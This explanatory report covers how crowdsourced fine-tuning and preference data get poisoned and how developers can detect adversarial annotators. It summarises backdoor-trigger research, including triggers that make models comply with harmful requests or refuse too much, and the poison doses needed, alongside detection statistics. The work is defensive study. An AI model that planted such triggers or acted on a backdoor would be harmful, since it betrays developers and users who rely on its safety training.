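# Detecting poisoned training data from adversarial crowd annotators

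## How crowdsourced fine-tuning data is collected and poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate submission of training examples that make a machine-learning model behave in a way its developer does not want. Large language models face this risk because developers adapt them using examples and judgements from many outside people, including paid contractors, volunteers and chatbot users. A contributor, or annotator, is any person or account that supplies such material. Most contributors mean well, so detection means finding the few who don't, or at least their data, among thousands of people whose submissions nobody has time to read closely.

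Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, which teaches it to predict the next word. They then fine-tune it to be a useful assistant or to specialise in a field such as mathematics. Crowd contributors supply data for the fine-tuning stage.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of instructions and written responses. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make each response more probable when the model is given its instruction. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, note that these datasets often contain only thousands of examples. A single busy contributor can therefore supply a noticeable share of the data.

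Preference training works from comparisons. A contributor sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and that mark is a preference label. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every response a score r. The standard assumption is that a person choosing between responses a and b to a prompt x picks a with probability

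P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training on each label raises the reward model's score for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The update's weight is one minus the probability that the model already gave to that choice. If the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9, a correct label has weight 0.1, while a flipped label has weight 0.9 in the opposite direction. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

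Reward models are meant to automate human judgement because human labour is scarce, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This automation also lets a bad label affect outputs that no annotator ever saw. A poisoned dataset can also enter training twice. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses from a poisoned preference dataset, then used that model as the starting point for both the reward model and the assistant.

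### Routes into the training data

Much of the data comes from paid annotation. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes labour brokers, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, that recruit coders, lawyers, journalists and other professionals to write prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its outputs. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

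Developers often know their annotators only through a vendor. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, used a local annotation firm that started with about 200 candidates, and the project kept the 70 who passed an assessment. The firm trained the workers, assigned their tasks and did the first review of each finished batch. A developer in that position can trace a bad contributor only with the records the firm kept and is willing to share.

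Furukawa and Oprea define two settings for data that comes from outsiders. In the direct-submission setting, contributors submit complete conversation transcripts or instruction–response pairs, so an attacker can write both the prompts and the responses. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was trained on conversations that users had shared through a site called ShareGPT. Hired contractors wrote GSM8K, a set of math questions and solutions. Furukawa and Oprea also count it as direct submission, because paying contributors doesn't change how much of the record they control.

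In the hosted-interaction setting, a provider keeps eligible chats between users and its own model and trains on them later. The attacker writes only the instructions, and the hosted model writes the responses. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections of this type. Commercial services also train on user chats. For example, consumer ChatGPT plans allow it unless the user opts out, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

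Control over the response seems to make poisoning more effective. Furukawa and Oprea tested an attack meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal questions that other contributors had written. They added 100 poisoned records to 5,040 clean ones. With mathematical data, one 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 2.38% of the other contributors' questions nearly word for word without any poison, 3.49% when the attack came through hosted chats, and 8.44% when the attacker submitted records directly. Part of the gap between the two attacks may have another cause, as Furukawa and Oprea acknowledge. Their direct submissions used questions of the same type as the clean data, while the hosted chatbot made up its own, which could be repetitive or off the mark.

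A project can also combine these routes. In an OpenAI project called Project Lily, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, so a single record can contain a user's prompt and a contractor's judgement. Some preference data involves no hired annotator. One of the two datasets in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of poisoned preference data, takes its roughly 349,000 training pairs from the up-votes and down-votes of an online community.

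### Careless, spamming, biased and adversarial contributors

A careless contributor tries to do the task but gets some of it wrong. Poor working conditions cause many of these errors. Raters in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* complain of vague instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits. A contractor told bianet that the client cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

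A spammer gives answers that do not depend on the item, usually to earn money with little effort. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes workers as aiming to maximise their rewards and says they may be strategic about effort. Where checks are weak, the strategy that takes the least effort is to click at random. Pasting the task into a chatbot is a borderline case, because the answer depends on the item but not on the contributor's own judgement.

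A biased contributor reads the item and answers sincerely, but by a different standard from the developer's. An adversarial annotator gives wrong or slanted data on purpose. Adversarial annotators who coordinate their answers are called colluding annotators, and multiple accounts controlled by one person or group are called Sybil accounts.

These definitions depend on the annotator's intention, but a dataset contains only their answers. Someone who sincerely likes long responses and someone who wants the model to ramble will submit much the same labels. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack of this kind, which flips preference rankings to make the trained model write longer responses.

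Honest contributors also disagree often. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators, while a spammer who picks at random between two responses will agree with anyone about 50% of the time. On 20 shared items, two honest raters should agree on about 12.6 and a spammer and an honest rater on about 10, but chance alone moves either count by around two. The gap reaches three standard deviations only after about 130 shared items. A rater who always inverts an honest judgement would stand out sooner, at 37% agreement, but one who does so only on a single rare topic would have almost the same overall agreement rate as an honest rater.

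A buyer also cannot count on noise from honest annotators to cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without holding any real preference, and found that the resulting inconsistency was skewed in particular directions in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such a skew can look like a coordinated attack when there is none. Screening out "noisy" annotators also changes what the model learns, which is a drawback even if some of them were spammers.

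### Documented incidents

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 describe plenty of spam and very little sabotage. The most detailed spam case concerns Scale AI, the labelling company in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells an Inc. magazine investigation that drew on internal documents. It reported that between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a Scale programme for Google, which was supposed to employ experts, submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated reasoning. Former contractors said that many spammers were still paid, that some came back through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) after Scale had caught them, and that one team received 800 spammers at once. Scale called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached a customer. Both accounts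 may be partly true, and outsiders can't tell how much of the spam Google trained on.

More recent complaints are mostly about workers using chatbots. Cox reported in September 2026 that multiple contractors on OpenAI work had lost their positions for it, and one source said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it removes experts as soon as it confirms AI use. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion, and their guidelines forbid automated AI detectors as unreliable. One worker told New Scientist that only the most careless get caught, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Identity fraud also occurs, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a trade in verified annotator accounts.

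The only claim of sabotage in this coverage comes from an anonymous contractor who has trained models for various AI companies. The contractor told Cox of sometimes deliberately picking the worst response to damage the training, and at other times choosing at random without paying attention. By this account, the same person acted as both an adversary and a spammer. IBTimes Australia prints a longer quotation in which the contractor doubts that it makes much difference, since hundreds of others also rate prompt results.

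As of early October 2026, no laboratory or labelling company appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which a paid annotator deliberately poisoned training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who urge people to poison AI models, but they target data from the web, not paid annotation. The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because a company that caught a saboteur would have little reason to announce it, and a company with poor checks would not catch one. Without confirmed cases, research on detecting such annotators has to rely on attacks that researchers stage themselves.

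### Forms of poison

Flipping labels is the simplest form of poisoning. The contributor labels the worse response as better, or a harmful text as harmless. The text is ordinary and only the label is wrong, so a filter that checks for strange content won't detect the poisoning.

Attackers can poison the text of the responses by slanting it. In *Best-of-Venom*, the attacker pairs replies that express a chosen sentiment with replies that the original dataset had rejected or that express the opposite sentiment. Any one slanted reply may pass as somebody's opinion, and the slant shows only across many examples on the same subject.

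Other poison ties the unwanted behaviour to a trigger, which is a word, topic or task that activates it. The model behaves normally otherwise, so tests on ordinary prompts can miss the problem. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that triggers have grown from single tokens to long text templates, themes and cues that carry across languages. They advise thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern instead of a fixed string. A detector that searches for rare strings would probably miss a trigger that is a common theme.

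The condition can cover a whole task, such as every request for a translation or a summary. Furukawa and Oprea's attack is close to this. Its poisoned records are requests to write a question about some topic, and the effect spread to questions the attacker had never seen. Such records contain no odd phrase, because people often make requests like these.

In the broadest case, the poisoned behaviour does not depend on any condition. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a model that departs from its safety policy across a broad range of inputs, for example by refusing too little or too much. Their experiments found that entirely benign fine-tuning samples can also weaken a model's safety training, so a loss of safety after fine-tuning does not prove that anybody poisoned the model.

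### What a data buyer can examine

What a buyer can check depends on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Several answers per item | Gold answers | Account records | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and preferences from paid annotators | Yes, if the buyer pays for overlap | Yes | Yes, mostly with the vendor | Yes |
| Pairs written by paid annotators | Rarely | Only where an answer is checkable, as in mathematics | Yes, mostly with the vendor | Yes |
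| Transcripts from volunteers | Rarely | Rarely | Often thin | Yes |
| Retained chats | No | No | Log-in and usage data | Yes |

When annotators produce labels, the buyer learns most from giving the same item to several people. If five people judge the same pair of responses, the buyer can compare their judgments, estimate who is reliable and look for groups that make the same errors. The buyer can also test each person directly by mixing in gold questions, which are items with a known answer. Both methods suit tasks with a short list of possible answers.

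Each written pair in crowdsourced supervised fine-tuning data usually has one writer, so there are no other answers to compare it with. This is the central difficulty with such data, and methods built for labels do not carry over. Five people paid to answer the same instruction would write five different texts, all perhaps acceptable, with no majority answer. A reviewer can approve or reject a pair, but this adds an opinion of the text rather than an independent second answer. The buyer can examine only the text, the writer's other submissions, the writer's account and the trained model.

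Account records cover identity checks, payment details, log-in locations and working times. Scale AI's platform Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and uses "real-time behavioral signals". Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports that workers described software that tracks activity and captures screenshots, though a source told the outlet that the software is meant to ensure accurate payment. These records can show that an account is suspicious without showing that any particular pair is bad.

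A developer can inspect the trained model whatever kind of data was used, but only after paying for the training. A model audit, which is a search for unwanted behaviour in the model itself, may find a problem without identifying which of several thousand examples caused it.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of poisoned items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned. If π is the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

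precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

Furukawa and Oprea's experiments included a mixture with 100 poisoned pairs among 5,140. On that mixture, a hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 90 poisoned pairs and 252 of the 5,040 clean ones. Although both rates look respectable, precision would be about 26% (90 of 342), so nearly three in four flagged pairs would be honest work.

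The cause is the low base rate of poisoning. Clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones by about fifty to one, so even a small error rate on clean pairs produces more false flags than a high detection rate produces correct ones. For at least half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate below 1.8%. If only one pair in a thousand were poisoned, the original detector's precision would fall below 2%.

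Many papers combine precision P and recall R into a single figure, the F1 score, which equals 2PR / (P + R). The hypothetical detector scores about 0.41, slightly above the 0.378 of the best text filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried. F1 ignores how many clean items the detector correctly leaves alone, and it doesn't show whether a poor score comes from missed poison or from clean items wrongly flagged. A developer who can do without 252 good pairs may accept the hypothetical detector as it stands, but one who plans to dismiss the people who wrote them should not.

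## How many poisoned examples it takes to change a model

A screen that removes 90% of the poisoned examples from a dataset is good enough only if the remaining 10% are too few to change the model. To find out how many are enough, researchers fine-tune models on datasets with known amounts of poison and record the attack success rate, which is the percentage of relevant test prompts that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. They report the amount of poison either as a count of examples or as a share of the dataset. Either works within one experiment, but for a developer whose dataset is a hundred times larger, using the share gives an estimate of the poisoned examples needed that is a hundred times higher than using the count.

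### Doses in instruction data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, assumed an attacker who could place 50 to 500 poisoned examples in a much larger pool. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten tasks. The attack aimed to make the models classify any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive, and they tested it on negative texts from thirteen tasks not used in training. With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts.

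Poisoned examples with correct labels were weaker but still worked. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Because the error rate levels off quickly, a filter that cut the number of poisoned examples from 400 to 100 would remove three quarters of the poison but less than a third of the effect. AutoPoison, another attack from 2023, made models insert advertisements into their answers or refuse too many requests, according to *Best-of-Venom*.

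More recent models are vulnerable to smaller doses. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples train the model to include a name, place, animal or year chosen by the attacker when it does one task, such as writing a poem from a title. On the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8% across 16 versions of the poison. With the version that worked best on each model, the success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models, with a high of 91.5%, and was 57.1% for the other.

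The effect was mostly limited to the chosen task. On unrelated tasks, the planted item appeared in 0.47% of answers on average. Three models averaged more than 0.5%, but no configuration exceeded 6.6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average, so a developer who checked only general ability would see nothing wrong.

Success depended heavily on the task. Average rates fell to 22.0% and 12.3% on two other writing tasks that left the model less freedom. On the harder of these, Sun and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned examples to 20 for one 7-billion-parameter model. The success rate rose in seven of the eight versions they tried, once from 4.8% to 28.6%, and fell in the eighth from 19.6% to 9.0%. With so few poisoned examples, it probably matters a good deal which ones get through. The main runs all used 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean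 ones, so they can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their 1% share of the data.

### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately. In their best-known result, 250 poisoned pre-training documents were enough to compromise models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Hired annotators do not write pre-training data, so the paper's fine-tuning experiments matter more here.

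In those experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase followed them. They varied the dataset's total size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. In one set of runs, the trigger made the model answer in German, and the attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

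The Llama runs don't show what happens when a developer adds tens of thousands of refusals. Each dataset contained exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the additional clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The German runs partly address this limitation, because every clean example in them was a question answered in English, which is the behaviour the poison was meant to override.

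The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Developers usually shuffle their data, which removes that protection.

We can learn little about the effect of model size from these fine-tuning experiments, since they used one size of Llama and a commercial model. Other evidence is mixed, so developers can't assume that a bigger model is safer. In the James Bond experiment of Wan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million one. In a second attack, meant to worsen the model's performance on any task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0. Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and attack success after controlling for other factors.

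Training settings have a clearer effect. In the German runs with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's parameters. Wan and colleagues cut the error rate on James Bond texts from 92.8% to 21.4% by stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten, but this also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

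The difference is even larger in *PoisonForge*, where the average attack success rate across three models was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 4.7% when training updated every parameter. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the poison being diluted across many more parameters. However, their full-parameter runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, which could explain part of it. A published estimate of how many poisoned examples an attack needs applies to a particular training setup, and a developer who changes the setup should measure the number again.

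### Doses in preference data

Poisoning a reward model is easy, but getting the assistant to learn the behaviour is harder. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, an annotator adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Clean reward models, built on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, scored the safer response higher about three quarters of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) lowered that figure to 42.5% for the smaller model and 45.1% for the larger one when the trigger was present.

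Yet the assistants trained with poisoned reward models stayed safe until about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. One likely reason is that during reinforcement learning the assistant writes the responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls neither. The paper also suggests that RLHF may be less sensitive to a few hostile annotators because it already has to handle a lot of honest disagreement.

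The 5% threshold depends on the number of training passes and the topics of the poisoned conversations. At 3%, the attack failed after one pass of reinforcement learning but worked after two, though more weakly. It also worked at 3% when all the poisoned conversations were about murder, but the effect spread little to other harmful topics.

*Best-of-Venom* reports success with a smaller share of poisoned data. Its attacker uses slanted replies to make the assistant mention a chosen company or group in a positive or negative light. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of the larger of two datasets (3,500 pairs) and 4.6% of the smaller (2,000 pairs). The assistant had 11 billion parameters and the reward model had 3 billion, and both came from Google's FLAN-T5 family. The assistant was trained for three rounds, each time on the replies that the reward model ranked highest.

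The attack counted as successful if the intended message appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked replies by the end and had been growing more common. It succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. Positive messages appeared in at least 95% of replies for all six targets in the smaller dataset and four of six in the larger. Five of the negative attacks never got past 3% of replies.

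The 1% figure understates how much poisoning this attack took, because the poisoned replies also went into supervised fine-tuning, where they made up 5.1% of the larger dataset's examples. When a reward model trained on clean data ranked the same assistant's replies, it picked few of the poisoned ones until they were the majority. The paper therefore recommends using separate sources for the two stages, so that one group of contributors cannot poison both.

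*RLHFPoison*, the attack that makes replies longer, flips selected preference labels instead of random ones. Careful selection may not greatly reduce the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoning the conversations with the clearest difference between the two responses had about the same effect as poisoning random ones, at least on the reward model.

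Nobody seems to have settled whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters in preference training. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* gives some evidence for the share, because two passes over data that was 3% poisoned had less effect than one pass at 5%, even though the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the size of the dataset never changed. Souly and colleagues did not test preference training, but they reviewed earlier attacks on it and on fine-tuning, and concluded that none had examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

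The Llama runs weaken one earlier conclusion. The study of poisoned human feedback found that supervised fine-tuning alone, even with 5% or 10% poison, did not make the trigger work on unseen prompts, and it attributed the trigger's generalisation to reinforcement learning. The Llama runs used only supervised fine-tuning, yet the trigger worked on harmful questions the model had never seen, so skipping reinforcement learning does not protect a model.

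### The same doses in 10,000 and 1,000,000 pairs

The table applies each published dose to two other dataset sizes, first assuming that the poisoned share of the data matters, then assuming that the number of poisoned examples does. All of these doses worked, but smaller ones may also have worked.

| Source | Dose in the experiment | Needed in 10,000 if share matters | Needed in 1,000,000 if share matters | Needed in either if count matters |
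|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 100 (about 2%) | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 (1%) | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors* | about 2,100 (5%) | 500 | 50,000 | about 2,100 |
| *Best-of-Venom*, larger dataset | 3,500 (1%) | 100 | 10,000 | 3,500 |

One contributor could write 100 poisoned pairs in a few days. Supplying 50,000 would take a large group or a great many Sybil accounts, which would leave more traces. A developer with a million pairs should therefore worry about lone saboteurs if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, but only about organised campaigns if it depends on their share of the dataset.

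For supervised fine-tuning, evidence from datasets of up to 100,000 examples suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, and lone saboteurs are a real concern. For preference data, the cautious course is to assume whichever rule, fixed number or fixed share, requires fewer poisoned pairs. Based on the human-feedback study, that would be 500 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 (the same share as in the study) and 2,100 in a dataset of a million (the same number as in the study).

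### The recall a screen needs

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their Llama results. If n is the number of examples in the dataset and b the number of poisoned ones, then

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^b)).

As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero and success climbs towards 86%. For n = 10,000, the formula gives about 1% success at 5 poisoned examples, 11% at 10, 55% at 20 and 78% at 30. Dataset size has little influence. Reaching 50% takes about 19 examples in 10,000 and about 22 in 1,000,000, though the second figure goes beyond the sizes tested.

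Suppose that an attacker submits D poisoned examples and the developer can tolerate at most m of them in the training data. The screen's recall R must then satisfy

R ≥ 1 − m/D.

The developer decides what success rate is tolerable. If the limit is 10%, the formula gives m = 9 for 10,000 pairs and m = 12 for 1,000,000. If the limit is 1%, it gives m = 4 and m = 7, respectively.

| Poisoned pairs submitted | Recall for 10% limit, 10,000 pairs | Recall for 10% limit, 1,000,000 pairs | Recall for 1% limit, 10,000 pairs | Recall for 1% limit, 1,000,000 pairs |
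|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 76% | 92% | 86% |
| 100 | 91% | 88% | 96% | 93% |
| 250 | 96.4% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| 500 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 98.6% |

The screen can have slightly lower recall on the larger dataset, but it wrongly flags far more clean pairs there. With 100 poisoned pairs, the 10% limit and a screen that wrongly flags 5% of clean pairs, it would flag 91 poisoned pairs and 495 clean ones in the smaller dataset. In the larger dataset, it would flag 88 poisoned pairs and almost 50,000 clean ones.

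These recall figures are also averages, so more poisoned examples may survive than they suggest. If a screen has a 91% chance of catching each of 100 poisoned pairs, independently of the others, more than nine will survive about two times in five. To keep the number to nine or fewer 95% of the time, the screen would need recall of between 94% and 95%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because one attacker's examples tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss most of them.

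The formula is only a rough guide. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data or the fitting method can produce a different formula. Their formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts 80% success at about 35 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000, well below the 50 to 90 that the German runs needed.

The relationship between dose and success also differs between attacks. According to the Llama formula, cutting the dose from 100 to 50 would barely reduce success. But when Wan and colleagues removed 6.3% of their training set, including half of the 100 mislabelled examples, errors fell from 92.8% to 35.2%. In *PoisonForge*, by contrast, ten examples were enough for success rates above 70% on most models, so a screen that let nine through could still fail.

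Attacks on preference data may require much more poison. In the human-feedback study, one pass of reinforcement learning produced a working trigger at 5% poison but not at 3%, so a screen that caught only about 40% of the poisoned examples would have stopped that attack. With a second pass of reinforcement learning, the trigger would have worked even at 3%.

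## Estimating each annotator's reliability from overlapping labels

When several people label the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing any correct answers. This is useful for preference data, where correct answers are hard to obtain.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine overlapping labels is majority voting, which gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that this treats all annotators as equally reliable and their answers as independent. Labels also cost money, so many items have too few for a meaningful vote.

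Spammers can win a majority vote without coordinating. According to *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013), they commonly choose the same label every time, often the first on the list. If three of an item's five annotators always choose the first label, that label wins regardless of the item's content.

A developer might instead score annotators by how well they agree with everyone else and remove the lowest scorers. But Hovy and colleagues note that removing the person who agrees least always raises the agreement among the others, even if that person's labels were good. The developer could therefore keep removing people to raise agreement until only one annotator was left.

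Weighted voting, which counts reliable annotators' labels more heavily, would be better. But measuring reliability seems to require the true labels, and finding those seems to require knowing which annotators are reliable.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates and the true answers together. They were studying errors in patient records, where the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Most later methods for crowdsourced labels build on their model.

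The model has two sets of unknowns. The first is the share of items with each true label, written f_t for label t. The second is a confusion matrix for each annotator, with a row for every true label and a column for every possible answer. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that annotator j answers k when the true label is t, so each row adds up to one. A perfect annotator's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the matrix of someone who avoids choosing between two responses has high values in the column for ties.

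Dawid and Skene also assume conditional independence. Once the true label is fixed, knowing that one annotator made a mistake does not help to predict whether another did. If y_ij is annotator j's answer on item i, the probability of all the answers to that item is then

P(answers to i) = Σ_t f_t × Π_j C_j(t, y_ij),

where the product covers only the annotators who labelled the item. The log-likelihood of the whole dataset is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all items. The developer wants the values of f and C that make it as large as possible.

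Maximising the likelihood directly is hard because the true labels are unknown, so expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps. It usually starts from the vote shares, so an item that four of five annotators labelled "yes" starts with an 80% probability of being "yes".

- **Maximisation step.** Treat the current label probabilities w_i(t) as fractional counts and recompute the annotators' error rates and the label frequencies. C_j(t, k) becomes the sum of w_i(t) over the items that j labelled k, divided by the sum of w_i(t) over all the items that j labelled. The new f_t is the average of w_i(t) over all items.
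- **Expectation step.** Use the new error rates to recompute the probability of each true label by Bayes' rule: w_i(t) = f_t Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s f_s Π_j C_j(s, y_ij).

No round can lower the likelihood, and the developer stops when the estimates settle. The algorithm is slow, as Dawid and Skene acknowledged, and it guarantees only a local optimum, so a bad starting point can lead to a bad solution.

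### Why a consistently wrong annotator is useful

Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and the two answers are equally common in the dataset. Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 30%, whichever answer is true. Anna says "yes", while Ben and Carl say "no".

Each annotator's contribution to the log-odds of "yes" is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of their answer if the truth is "yes", divided by its probability if the truth is "no".

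- Anna's "yes" contributes ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.
- Ben's "no" contributes ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39.
- Carl's "no" contributes ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

The total is 1.66, so the probability of "yes" is about 0.84, even though the majority said "no". Carl's "no" is evidence for "yes" because he is usually wrong. If he had been a spammer who answered at random, his label would have contributed ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and the probability of "yes" would have been 0.69.

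That calculation assumes the accuracies are known, but EM has to estimate them. Suppose the same three people label 100 items. Given their accuracies, we expect all three to agree on 23 items, Anna to differ from the other two on 15, Ben on 11 and Carl on 51. The table shows EM's results for those counts when it starts from the majority vote.

| | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
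| Agreement with the majority | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| EM estimate after one more round | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| EM estimate after four more rounds | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Carl looks like a spammer and Ben looks better than Anna if we judge them by how often they agree with the majority. With EM, Carl's estimated accuracy soon falls below chance, and further rounds slowly bring the estimates for Anna and Ben towards their true values. Majority voting would get about 80 of the 100 labels right, and voting with the correct weights would get about 90. That is no better than copying Anna's labels, but a developer who had only the votes would have chosen to copy Ben's.

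An adversarial annotator who inverts every label is easy to handle if enough honest people label the same items. The inversion shows up in the annotator's estimated confusion matrix, and the model reverses the labels automatically. However, someone who misread the instructions and used the scale backwards would produce the same matrix.

### How much the model improves on voting

Ibrahim and colleagues compare majority voting and Dawid–Skene with EM on three sets of yes-or-no labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Using Dawid–Skene instead of majority voting lowered the error rate from 21.3% to 12.0% on 108 items from a bird-recognition dataset, from 34.9% to 30.0% on a text-retrieval dataset, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

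Modelling annotators doesn't always give better results than voting. On the sentence test, two methods that describe each annotator with a single number did far worse, with error rates of 39.8% and 49.1%.

The gains can also disappear when the question is a matter of taste. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) collected 25 judgments on each of 600 forum replies and compared majority voting with three methods that weight annotators, including Dawid and Skene's. The weighted methods gave no clear improvement. EM's reliability scores came closest to the workers' actual scores on 200 reference items, but they tended to be too high. Preference labels are probably more like sarcasm labels than bird labels, so the model is likely to help with them less than the first three datasets suggest.

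### Simpler descriptions of an annotator

With K possible labels, a full confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters per annotator, which is 2 for yes-or-no questions and 20 for a five-point scale. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that the full model often overfits small datasets by fitting noise in the labels.

The one-coin model describes each annotator with a single number, p_j, the probability that annotator j gives the right label. The annotator picks each wrong label with probability (1 − p_j) / (K − 1). The example with Anna, Ben and Carl used this model. Estimating it takes fewer labels, but it can't represent a person who recognises harmless responses well and harmful ones badly. Li and Yu also describe a compromise with K numbers per annotator, one accuracy for each true label.

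Other researchers wanted a measure aimed specifically at spammers. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose answers have the same probabilities whatever the true label is. In a confusion matrix with one row per true label, all the rows are equal. For yes-or-no questions, let α be the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is "yes", and β the probability of answering "no" when the truth is "no". Their score is

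S = (α + β − 1)².

The score is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. With more than two possible labels, it adds up the squared differences between every pair of rows in the annotator's confusion matrix and divides by K(K − 1), where K is the number of possible labels, to stay between 0 and 1.

Unlike accuracy, the score does not depend on how common each label is. An annotator who marks every response "harmless" in a dataset that is 95% harmless has 95% accuracy but a score of zero.

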